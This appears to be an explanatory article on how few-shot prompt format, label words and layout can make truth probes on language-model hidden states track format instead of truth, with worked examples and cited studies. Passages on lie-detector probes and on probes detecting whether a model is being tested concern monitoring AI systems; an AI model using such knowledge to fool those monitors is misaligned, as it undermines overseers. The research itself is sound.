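# How few-shot prompt format affects truth probes in language models

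## How a few-shot prompt becomes a dataset for a truth probe

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a sentence is true from the numbers a language model computes internally while processing it. Researchers build these probes because models write confident falsehoods, sometimes about facts they get right under a different prompt, and a probe that detected truth could flag those answers. Training a probe takes many true and false examples, each given to the model as text. That text is often a few-shot prompt, which shows the model several worked examples, called demonstrations, before the item it must answer. Prompt format means every choice about the prompt other than the item itself, from the wording of the template to the order of the demonstrations, and a probe can track those choices instead of truth.

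A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token from the output of the layer below. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. OpenAI's GPT-3, presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), has 96 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 960 hidden states, each with 12,288 numbers.

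In models of this kind, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the tokens before it. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason for reading the final token, whose vector can draw on the whole text. Demonstrations come before the item, so anything in them can affect the item's hidden states, which the probe reads.

### One sentence, one prompt

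Take the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a template that turns such a sentence into a classification task. With two demonstrations made up for this example, the prompt reads:

```
The city of Lima is in Peru. This statement is: TRUE
The city of Oslo is in Kenya. This statement is: FALSE
The city of Paris is in France. This statement is:
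```

The correct next token is TRUE. Everything on these three lines except the sentence about Paris is a format choice, and so is the place where the researcher takes the vector.

| Format choice | In this prompt | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Template | "[statement] This statement is: [label]" | "Is it true that [statement]? Answer: [label]" |
| Separator | One line break between examples | A blank line, or a row of symbols |
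| Label words | TRUE and FALSE | Yes and No, or A and B |
| Number of demonstrations | Two | None (a zero-shot prompt), or dozens |
| Order of demonstrations | True one first | False one first |
| Labels of demonstrations | Both correct | One or both wrong |
| Reading position | Before the answer, at the last colon | At the answer, after adding TRUE or FALSE |

To build a dataset, the researcher keeps the two demonstrations fixed and changes only the last statement. It might be "The city of Paris is in Peru" in one prompt, and the next two prompts might use a pair of statements about Cairo. The researcher runs each prompt through the model once and stores the hidden state at one layer and one position with the statement's truth label. A thousand statements give a thousand labelled vectors, and the probe is a classifier fitted to them. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation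 Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of work into constructing inputs, collecting hidden states and calculating a direction from them. Researchers make most format choices while constructing inputs.

Because the demonstrations are the same for every item, they cannot by themselves separate true items from false ones. They can still change what all the vectors contain, so a probe fitted with one set of demonstrations may behave differently with another.

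### Why use demonstrations at all

Asking a base model directly whether a statement is true works poorly, because the model has only been trained to continue text. After "The city of Paris is in France. Is that right?" it may well continue with another question or a paragraph about tourism, since both are plausible text. Two finished examples make it far more likely that the next token is TRUE or FALSE.

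The current terms for this method come from Brown and colleagues. A few-shot prompt contains several demonstrations, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. None of these prompts changes the model's weights. Brown and colleagues note that even a person may not know what form an answer should take without an example, as when asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with the full few-shot prompt.

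*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) separates four things that demonstrations supply, and disturbs them one at a time: the pairing of each input with its label, the kind of text the inputs come from, the set of possible labels, and the overall layout. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label directly. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups compared. Four demonstrations did clearly better than none, and going beyond about eight added little. A good part of the benefit therefore comes from the format itself, so it is hard to treat the demonstrations as neutral context for the item.

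Few-shot demonstrations do not fully make up for a badly chosen format. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares two versions of multiple-choice questions, one in which the model picks a symbol and one in which it continues the text. Demonstrations helped most in whichever version a model handled worse, but even with ten demonstrations, its accuracy there often stayed below its zero-shot accuracy in the better version.

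Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, need demonstrations less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that they do much better than base models on zero-shot tasks, and demonstrations can even get in the way. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) uses zero-shot prompts for its instruction-tuned models because, under few-shot prompts, they tended to open with a pleasantry instead of giving only the answer. So if a researcher probes a base model with few-shot prompts and its tuned version with zero-shot prompts, any difference between the two probes may come from the prompts as much as from the training.

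Demonstrations also let a researcher use the model's own TRUE or FALSE answer to classify a statement, so few-shot prompting is an alternative to a probe as well as part of building one.

### Reading before the answer or at it

The Paris prompt has three natural places to take the vector: the full stop after "France", the final colon, and the answer token, if the researcher adds TRUE or FALSE to the text.

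Marks and Tegmark have some evidence on how the full stop and the colon differ. They ran LLaMA-2-13B, a base model from Meta, on two few-shot prompts that differed only in the city named in the last statement, which was true in one prompt and false in the other. They copied hidden states, one at a time, from the run with the true statement into the run with the false one, and measured the change in the odds of TRUE over FALSE. Copying the state at the end of the statement, around its full stop, had a large effect. So did copying the state at the colon that ends the prompt, but that state already encoded the coming label word, since decoding it directly gave tokens such as "True" and "TRUE". A vector from the colon therefore contains the model's prediction of the answer under this particular template, while a vector from the full stop comes from before the text that prompts for an answer.

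Other researchers read the hidden state at the answer itself. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), Orgad and colleagues found that signals of truthfulness concentrate in the exact answer tokens, which is one reason to read there. One lie detector in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), for example, follows a model's reply with the question "Did you lie?" and reads the hidden state at the Yes or No that the model generates.

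Researchers who read the hidden state at the answer usually use contrast pairs, which are pairs of prompts meant to differ only in the concept under study. For the Paris item, the pair would be the prompt ending in TRUE and the same prompt ending in FALSE. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) made contrast pairs from zero-shot prompts by answering each question once with "Yes" and once with "No". The hidden states from many such pairs form a contrastive activation dataset, which the methods in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) take as input.

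One of these two prompts ends in the word TRUE and the other in FALSE. The hidden state at a token reflects which token it is, so the two vectors differ in their final word as well as in whether the completed text is correct. Burns and colleagues identify this as a problem because only the correctness is of interest.

A simplified model shows when the two come apart. Suppose the hidden state at the answer token is

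$$h = m + a\,w + c\,t,$$

where $m$ is common to all prompts, $w$ is the effect of the label word ($a = +1$ for TRUE and $-1$ for FALSE) and $t$ is the effect of correctness ($c = +1$ for a right answer and $-1$ for a wrong one). If the dataset contains only true statements, every right answer ends in TRUE and every wrong answer ends in FALSE. The average right answer minus the average wrong one is then $2w + 2t$, and no amount of extra data of the same kind will separate the word from the truth. With equal numbers of true and false statements, half of the right answers end in each word, $w$ cancels, and the difference is $2t$. Real hidden states need not add up this neatly, so balancing is a sensible precaution more than a guarantee.

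Burns and colleagues also average the vectors for all prompts that end in "Yes" and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for "No". In the simplified model, this removes $w$. This step depends on balance too, because if the dataset had only true statements, the average over prompts ending in TRUE would also contain $t$, and subtracting it would remove the truth signal along with $w$.

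The same thing happens with letters. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) computes directions for behaviours such as refusal from two-option questions, using the hidden state at the "A" or "B" that ends the prompt. Those states always separate by letter. In a suitable dataset they also separate by behaviour, but only from about a third of the way up the layers. Wehner and colleagues therefore advise researchers to randomise which option comes first, so that neither the letter nor its position correlates with the concept.

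Moving the reading position back by one token helps only partly, because the direction can still track the answer's letter more than its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, took directions from just before the answer in multiple-choice questions about social norms, then reassigned the letters A, B and C among the answers. Adding the directions favoured the original letter more than the original meaning.

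Other methods use many tokens at once, either averaging the hidden states or scoring every token and keeping the highest score. A direction fitted at a single token may perform worse when used this way. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a direction fitted at the last token lost performance when the researchers used it to score every token, though they did not test whether a direction fitted on all the tokens would have done better. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a team that leaves the last few tokens of a response out of the average to stop the probe from using the output to predict truth.

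### From vectors to a direction

To choose a layer, Bao and colleagues compute the ratio of the distance between the true and false groups to the spread within each group at every layer, then take the layer with the highest ratio. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is layer 12, counting from zero.

With the vectors in hand, the simplest probe is the difference of means. Let $\mu^+$ be the average hidden state of the true items and $\mu^-$ that of the false items. The truth direction and the probe are

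$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top} x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\theta^{\top}x$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe. They first subtract the overall average from the data, so that the boundary between true and false is where the sum equals zero.

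Suppose hidden states had only two entries. Two true items sit at (3, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 2), and two false items sit at (1, 1) and (1, 3), with mean (1, 2). The difference between the means gives $\theta = (3, 0)$. A new item at (4, 5), minus the overall average of (2.5, 2), is (1.5, 3). Its score is 4.5, and $\sigma(4.5)$ is about 0.99, so the probe classifies it as true. The second entry doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both groups. Now suppose that every true item in the training set also ended in a particular label word, which added 4 to the second entry. The direction would become (3, 4), and the probe would score the label word along with the truth. The formula could not reveal this mistake, and accuracy on data of the same kind would look excellent.

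The logistic probe has nearly the same form,

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top} x + b),$$

but a fitting procedure chooses $\theta$ and the offset $b$ so as to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i)) \,\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a true item and 0 for a false one. The penalty is large when the probe is confident and wrong. Marks and Tegmark point out a side effect. If some other feature varies in the data and its direction overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts $\theta$ away from that feature to get a cleaner split. That is good for classification, but the resulting $\theta$ is no longer the best guess at where truth lies. They show that, under idealised assumptions, correcting the difference of means for the spread of the data, by using $\theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$ with $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix within the two groups, gives the same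 boundary that logistic regression finds. Two probes can therefore classify equally well and point in different directions.

Researchers most often report a probe's performance as an AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true item above a random false one. Suppose three true items score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false items score 0.6 and 0.2. The true item scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance. A value of 0 means that the probe ranks every false item above every true one, so it separates them perfectly but in reverse order. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so if a new prompt format raised every score by the same amount, accuracy at a fixed threshold could fall sharply while the AUROC stayed the same.

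As a sanity check, Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals, using hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B and then from a copy with random weights. All four probes had an AUROC of 1.0 on the real model and between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random one. The probes were therefore picking up something the model had acquired in training, though this check does not show what it was.

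Cosine similarity compares directions instead of performance. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ it is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^{\top}v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

their product divided by their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The clean direction (3, 0) and the contaminated one (3, 4) from the example above have a cosine similarity of 9/(3 × 5) = 0.6. In two dimensions that would be unremarkable, but two random vectors with thousands of entries nearly always land very close to 0, so 0.6 between two real probes means a substantial overlap.

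A low value does not prove that either probe is bad. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) trained a truthfulness probe on single attention heads, which are components inside a layer, then trained a second probe constrained to be perpendicular to the first. The second probe still performed better than chance. It therefore helps to have both measures, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses both to compare probes across prompt templates.

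### Bare statements

Marks and Tegmark used the few-shot prompt to find where to read hidden states, but left it out when they collected those states for their probes because they did not want the model "primed" to consider whether the statements were true. Their probe datasets consist of bare statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." with no demonstrations, label words or question, and they read the vector at the full stop. When they read at the last word instead, the vectors sometimes grouped by that word, a problem similar to the one with label words. For example, statements about China formed one cluster whether they were true or false.

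They chose the sentences carefully for the same reason. The city dataset covers cities of more than 500,000 people in well-known countries, with one true and one false statement about each city's country. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that ending in "China" doesn't indicate whether a statement is true. Other datasets contain translations of Spanish words, comparisons of two numbers, or pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or".

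True sentences also tend to be likely sentences, and a model trained to predict text must represent how probable the text is. The log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 in the city dataset and 0.95 in the Spanish translations, so a probe could do very well on either dataset by measuring plausibility instead of truth.

In negated statements, the more probable text tends to be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is still France, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between probability and truth is −0.63 in the negated city statements and −0.89 in the negated translations, so a probe that tracks plausibility should tend to label true statements false and false ones true. The direction that separates true from false statements can also depend on the form of the sentence. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B,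 true and false city statements separate along one axis, and their negations separate along the same axis in reverse. The two axes are roughly perpendicular in later layers and line up in still later ones. Probes trained on statements together with their opposites generalized better to new datasets, presumably because a feature like "these two names go together" predicts the wrong label in half of the training data.

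Their other control, a dataset called "likely", contains no factual claims. LLaMA-13B generated up to 100 tokens of free text, and the researchers chose either the most probable or the 100th most probable token as the final one. A probe trained to tell these texts apart is therefore a plausibility probe. It was accurate on the Spanish translations, where plausibility and truth nearly coincide, but worse than chance on datasets where they diverge. This is good evidence that plausibility alone cannot explain the better truth probes' results. Because all the statements are uncontroversial, however, the results do not show whether those probes detect truth or what people commonly believe, a limit that Marks and Tegmark acknowledge.

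Bare statements avoid the label words and demonstrations that complicate a few-shot dataset, but training on them fits the probe to a single, rather artificial kind of text. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a probe trained on such statements without chat markup can perform poorly on conversations.

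## The trace that format leaves in hidden states

A truth probe can track prompt format instead of truth only if the model's hidden states contain information about the format. Sclar, Choi and colleagues tested this with few-shot prompts in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). They measured how much trivial layout choices change a model's accuracy, then trained a classifier to identify the layout from a single hidden state. The classifier was almost always right. This result alone does not make truth probes unreliable, but a small worked model shows when format information would.

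### How much layout changes accuracy

Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates prompt formats. Each field in a prompt has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The rules vary the separators, the capitalisation of the descriptors, the spacing between fields and, in multiple-choice tasks, the numbering of the options. The descriptors themselves stay the same. The grammar could produce both of these versions of the Paris item:

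```
Statement: The city of Paris is in France.
Answer:
```

```
STATEMENT - The city of Paris is in France.
ANSWER -
```

The demonstrations in a prompt always have the same format as the item. Each task also uses the same demonstrations in the same order, so any change in accuracy comes from the layout.

"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" tested ten random formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one and five demonstrations, mainly on LLaMA-2 and Falcon models. The median gap between a task's best and worst format was 7.5 accuracy points. In a fifth of the tasks, the gap was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 set-up, and the largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. These gaps are lower bounds, because a larger sample can include better and worse formats. With 320 formats and one demonstration, the median gap for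 LLaMA-2-70B was 17.1 points.

Very small edits to the format can change accuracy greatly. In a stereotype classification task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Those figures come from ranking, which counts an answer as correct if the model gives it the highest probability among the valid options. When accuracy was measured on the text the model wrote, the version with colons did better, at 61.2% against 33.2%.

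No format tested was good in general. If one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also beat it on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, where chance would be 50%. When a format was edited twice in succession, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as often as it would if the formats were in random order. A researcher therefore can't pick a safe format for a probe by looking at it, or by copying one that worked on another model.

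### Identifying the format from one vector

For the second experiment, Sclar and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-7B on 31 tasks, with ten random formats and 1,000 items per task, in one-shot and five-shot versions. They took the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt, a vector of 4,096 numbers. They shortened it with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most and describes each vector by its position along them.

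They then trained a classifier on 800 vectors from each format and tested it on the other 200. Given the top 100 components, it identified the format with at least 98% accuracy in all 31 tasks, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers plotted only the top two components for two of the tasks, the ten formats formed visibly separate groups. Each group contained items with different content and answers, so the directions of greatest variation in those tasks mostly reflected layout.

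Tasks in which two components were enough to identify the format also tended to have larger accuracy gaps between formats. The correlation was 0.42 with one demonstration and 0.56 with five. The part of the hidden state that reveals the format therefore seems to be somewhat related to the answer, though the correlation is moderate and doesn't show that one causes the other.

The 98% figure needs some care when applied to truth probes. The classifier was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, so the result does not prove that a linear probe could identify every format, although the two-component plots make that likely. The classifier also used the last layer, which is closest to the model's output, while researchers tend to read truth from middle layers. Many of these formats end in different characters, such as a colon, a dash or a line break, so part of the classifier's success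 may come from the final token alone. A stricter test would compare formats that differ only earlier in the prompt.

### Format sensitivity in newer models

Most later studies measure answers instead of hidden states, and many use models from 2024. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the few-shot set-up closest to Sclar and colleagues' and changes only the character that separates one demonstration from the next. Across 30 punctuation marks and similar characters, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. Using a larger model didn't reduce the gap on a test of common-sense questions, where it was 29.1 points for the 8B Llama model and 40 for the 70B one. GPT-4o scored 78.6% on MMLU with "@" between the demonstrations and 33.0% with "?".

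Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt format comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models on 12 prompt templates and used a second language model to judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. For Gemma-2 on a set of science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 0.28 when they scored answers by option probabilities and 0.005 when they used the judge. The same criticism applies to Sclar and colleagues' ranking results, because they also rely on option probabilities.

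*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by varying the output instructions. The average gap between the best and worst of five layouts was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 for Phi-4. Much of Phi-4's gap came from answers that the scoring program could not read. When asked for a JSON object, for instance, Phi-4 usually began with a code-block marker that the instructions had forbidden, and its accuracy was 0.7%.

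These results are less reassuring about probes than about what the models know. If a new template makes a model word the same correct answer differently, a judge will accept both versions. But the hidden state before the answer, which a probe takes as input, must still differ, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from it. The judge also does not remove all of the sensitivity to format. When people checked answers to 300 questions in Hua and colleagues' study, correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions and varied for the rest.

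The evidence on the leading models of 2025 is behavioural and concerns wording and spacing more than few-shot layout. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and spacing changes lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as that of models with public weights, and that GPT-5, with its reasoning set to minimal, lost the most. Outside researchers cannot read either model's hidden states. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), covers four models and finds that a template is rarely best or worst for every question. The combination of template and question accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual questions. Sadrieh also cites work by Aissi and colleagues in which the hidden states of prompts clustered by wording more than by meaning. Newer models differ widely in how much format affects their answers, but none of this evidence suggests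 that their hidden states have stopped encoding format.

### When a readable format misleads a probe

Suppose each item has a truth value $y$, which is $+1$ if it is true and $-1$ if it is false, and appears in one of two formats, $s = +1$ or $s = -1$. Let its hidden state be

$$h = y\,u + 3s\,g,$$

where $u$ and $g$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Truth moves the hidden state along $u$, and format moves it three times as far along $g$. There is no noise, and $u$ separates true from false perfectly, so any mistake comes from how the researcher built the dataset.

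Now suppose that half of the training items are true, and that 80% of the true items but only 20% of the false ones have $s = +1$. Among the true items, the average of $s$ is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, and among the false ones it is $-0.6$. The two means and their difference are

$$\mu^+ = u + 1.8g, \qquad \mu^- = -u - 1.8g, \qquad \theta = \mu^+ - \mu^- = 2u + 3.6g.$$

The cosine similarity between this direction and the real truth direction is

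$$\cos(\theta,u) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 3.6^2}} \approx 0.49.$$

An imbalance like this can arise unintentionally, with the label word (TRUE or FALSE) as $s$. If 80% of the statements in a dataset are true and the researcher completes each one with both labels, 80% of the correct completions end in TRUE, but only 20% of the incorrect ones do.

To classify an item, the probe computes the score $\theta^\top h = 2y + 10.8s$ and compares it with a threshold. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) places the threshold halfway between the average scores of the two classes, which is zero here. The table compares these scores with those from a probe trained on balanced formats.

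| Item | Format | Score after 80/20 training | Score after balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | $s=+1$ | 12.8 | 2 |
| True | $s=-1$ | −8.8 | 2 |
| False | $s=+1$ | 8.8 | −2 |
| False | $s=-1$ | −12.8 | −2 |

After 80/20 training, the sign of the score depends only on the format. On new items with the same 80/20 pattern, the probe is still right 80% of the time, and its AUROC is 0.96. A researcher who tested it only on such items would probably think it was a good truth probe.

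Suppose the researcher then puts every test item in the format $s = +1$, half of them true. The true items score 12.8 and the false ones 8.8, so the ranking is perfect and the AUROC is 1. But all the scores are above zero, so the probe labels every item true and its accuracy is 50%.

If the pairing is fully reversed, with every true item at $s = -1$ and every false item at $s = +1$, the true items score −8.8 and the false ones 8.8, so the AUROC is 0. The model still represents truth along $u$ as before, and the inversion comes entirely from the training set.

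With balanced training, each format appears in half of the true items and half of the false ones. The format terms cancel, so $\theta = 2u$ and its cosine similarity with $u$ is 1. This probe makes no mistakes on any of the test sets above.

The imbalance needed to cause trouble can be much smaller than 80/20. Let $k$ be the strength of the format effect, which was 3 above, and let $r$ be the share of true items with $s = +1$ minus the share of false items with $s = +1$. If the two formats are equally common overall,

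$$\theta = 2u + 2kr\,g, \qquad \theta^\top h = 2\,(y + k^2 r\,s), \qquad \cos(\theta,u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2r^2}}.$$

Format determines the sign of the score once $k^2 r$ exceeds 1. With $k = 3$, that happens when $r$ is above 1/9, which corresponds to a split of about 56/44. At 60/40, the AUROC is still 0 when the pairing is fully reversed, even though the cosine similarity is 0.86, which most researchers would consider close agreement. Balancing true and false items does not prevent this, since the example has equal numbers of each throughout.

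Logistic regression would do better on the 80/20 data. A fifth of the items break the pattern linking format to truth, and the probe needs more than three times as much weight on $u$ as on $g$ to classify them correctly. If every true item has one format and every false item has the other, the probe has no such exceptions to learn from.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested a real case of this problem, though not one involving truth or few-shot prompts. Devbunova trained logistic probes on hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether a prompt came from a test of the model or from ordinary use. The test prompts were benchmark questions, and the ordinary ones were messages from real chats. Format matched the label perfectly because only the benchmark questions had a rigid layout.

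Devbunova then had another model rewrite chat messages as benchmark-style questions, and the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. It classified none of the conversational prompts from a dialogue benchmark as tests, although they counted as test prompts in this design. The worked model predicts both errors, because with perfect correlation the score depends on format wherever format and label disagree. Rewriting the chats in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe tracked the prompt's structure more than its style. The benchmark-style rewrites produced nearly the same error rate at every layer reported, from 8 to 31. This partly fills the gap left by Sclar and colleagues, who read only the last layer and used a non-linear classifier.

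When Devbunova trained on all four kinds of prompt together, the error on rewritten chats fell from 94.5% to 7.2%, and the probe correctly classified every conversational test prompt. But the training and test prompts came from the same four collections, and the conversational test prompts all came from one dataset, so the new probe may partly be detecting that dataset. This is good evidence that balancing the training prompts removed the reliance on layout, but weaker evidence that the remaining signal is about testing.

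*Probing the Probes* (2025) describes the same risk for concept probes in general. These probes often classify accurately while relying heavily on features that only correlate with the concept.

### Shift, correlation and rotation

A probe can fail for any of three reasons after the prompt format changes, and a classifier that identifies the format does not show which one applies.

The simplest effect is a constant shift, in which the new format adds the same vector to every hidden state. If a probe has learned $u$ correctly and the new format adds $1.5u$, true items move from 1 to 2.5 along $u$ and false ones from −1 to 0.5. The probe then labels every item true, but still ranks all the true items above the false ones. The researcher can correct the shift without truth labels by subtracting the average hidden state of the new prompts, as long as they contain a reasonable mix of true and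 false items. A shift perpendicular to the probe's direction doesn't change its output.

The correlation between format and label in the training set tilted $\theta$ towards $g$ in the worked model. Subtracting the test set's average would restore accuracy when all the test items had one format, but not when the pairing was reversed, because the average is then already zero. The reliable fix is to run every training item in every format. If that is impossible, subtracting each format's average from the training items in that format, as Burns and colleagues do for "Yes" and "No", can work. In the 80/20 case this removes $g$ completely but reduces the difference between the classes from $2u$ to $1.28u$, because each format's average includes some of the truth signal.

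In a rotation, the truth direction depends on the format. Suppose truth lies along $u$ when $s = +1$ but along another unit vector $v$, perpendicular to both $u$ and $g$, when $s = -1$. A frozen probe, which the researcher trains once and never changes, has an AUROC of 0.5 in the second format if it learned $u$ from the first. If the angle between $u$ and $v$ were 120 degrees instead of 90, true items would score below false ones and the AUROC would be 0. Subtracting an average cannot help, because the difference between true and false items points in a different direction in the second format.

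Balanced training cancels $g$ here as well, but it leaves

$$\theta = \tfrac12(2u) + \tfrac12(2v) = u + v.$$

This direction is a compromise, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each of the two directions. Without noise it still classifies both formats correctly, but the distance between true and false items along it falls from 2 to 1.41, so with noise it would make more mistakes than a separate probe for each format. It may also fail on a third format. If truth lay along another perpendicular direction there, the AUROC would be 0.5 again. In the extreme case where $v = -u$, the balanced difference of means is zero. The negated statements that Marks and Tegmark tested come close to this in early layers of LLaMA-2-13B.

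Training a new probe in each format helps distinguish a rotation from the other two effects. If the frozen probe's AUROC falls after balanced training while the new probe does well, the truth direction has probably changed. A low cosine similarity between the two probes' directions is weaker evidence, because a small training set can also make a direction unstable.

Sadrieh found that the effect of a template depends on the question, but it is hard to conclude from answers alone that this reflects a rotation rather than a constant shift. A template that raised the odds of TRUE by the same amount for every question would change the answer only where the odds were already close to even, so its effect would also appear to depend on the question.

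### Why principal components can select format

Some methods look for a truth direction without labels by taking the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance. These methods can pick out format instead of truth even when the formats are balanced. In the worked model, the variance is 1 along $u$ and $3^2 = 9$ along $g$, so the first component is $g$. This fits the plots by Sclar and colleagues, in which the top two components separated the formats.

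Contrast pairs can remove this problem. If the two prompts in a pair have the same format but opposite truth values, subtracting one hidden state from the other cancels the format and leaves $\pm 2u$. If the order of subtraction does not depend on truth, the sign varies across pairs, and the first principal component of the differences is $u$.

If the format varies within pairs, so that a randomly chosen prompt in each pair has $s = +1$ and the other has $s = -1$, the difference is

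$$d = \pm 2u \pm 6g,$$

with the two signs independent. The variance is now 4 along $u$ and 36 along $g$, and the first component is $g$ again. More pairs would only make the estimate of $g$ more precise.

The order of subtraction matters too. If the first prompt in every pair has $s = +1$ and the second has $s = -1$, the difference is $\pm 2u + 6g$. Principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting the average, here $6g$, so the first component is $u$. Differences have this form when the researcher always subtracts the "No" version of a contrast pair from the "Yes" version. But if the researcher always subtracts the false prompt from the true one while the format varies at random, the difference is $2u \pm 6g$. The average is then $2u$, and subtracting it removes the truth signal and leaves only the format.

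## Few-shot examples used to find a truth direction

Principal component analysis finds whatever varies most in a dataset, so using it to look for truth depends heavily on the examples and the template. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied it to examples taken from ordinary few-shot prompts. Their method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), answered questions more accurately on average than few-shot prompting, and they concluded that LLaMA-2 models have a consistent internal concept of truth. Later work has reproduced most of the accuracy figures but gives reasons to doubt that conclusion.

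The few-shot examples here are only training data. The model reads each one separately in a zero-shot template, so the experiments don't show how demonstrations affect the model's hidden states for an item that follows them.

### From demonstrations to a direction

For TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the template looks like this with a made-up question:

```
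Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer:
Question: Which country is Paris in?
Answer: France
The amount of truthfulness in the answer is
```

On most of the other benchmarks, the template asks about the "correctness" of an answer or fact. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday situations, it asks about "plausibility". The rest of the procedure is the same:

1. Take question–answer pairs from the few-shot examples, with right and wrong answers among them, and put each pair in the template.
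2. Run each prompt through the model and store the hidden state at the last token.
3. Pair these vectors at random and subtract one vector in each pair from the other.
4. Normalise the differences.
5. Compute their first principal component, which Zou and colleagues call the reading vector, $v$.
6. Use labelled examples to choose the sign of $v$ and the layer to read.

To answer a new multiple-choice question, the researcher puts each option in the template, normalises its hidden state $h$ the same way as the training data, and computes the score $v^\top h$. The option with the highest score is the prediction.

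Every TruthfulQA prompt ends in "is", so the vectors can't differ in their final token, unlike those from contrast pairs that end in TRUE and FALSE. They can still differ in anything else about the question or answer, such as topic or length.

### What "unsupervised" means here

Zou and colleagues call LAT unsupervised because calculating $v$ uses no labels, but labels are still needed afterwards to choose the sign of $v$ and a layer. A principal component has no natural sign, so $v$ and $-v$ are equally valid, and the wrong choice would score false answers above true ones. The choice of layer can also affect accuracy considerably. In one TruthfulQA test on the 13B model, average accuracy was 54.2% at the layer chosen on validation examples and 64.2% at the layer that turned out to be best.

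LAT also ranks statements without providing a threshold. A ranking is enough for multiple-choice questions, where the correct option only has to score highest, but not for classifying a single statement as true or false. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) takes the same component from random pairs, then fits an offset by logistic regression, which needs labels.

The pairing itself can contain label information. If a researcher draws two items independently, with hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$, then

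$$\operatorname{Cov}(h_i-h_j)=2\operatorname{Cov}(h).$$

Subtracting the activations of randomly paired prompts doubles the variance in every direction, so before normalisation it leaves the principal components unchanged. The first component then captures truth only if truth already varied more than anything else in the prompts. But if each pair contains a right and a wrong answer to the same question, subtraction removes much of what the two prompts share, as it does for contrast pairs. Building such pairs requires knowing which answers are right, even though the principal component analysis doesn't use those labels.

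Zou and colleagues used examples of this second kind in one of their TruthfulQA tests. Nguyen and Leng (2025) report in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that each question has one correct and one false answer, and only their order is random. The calculation in this case can fairly be called unsupervised, but the dataset less so.

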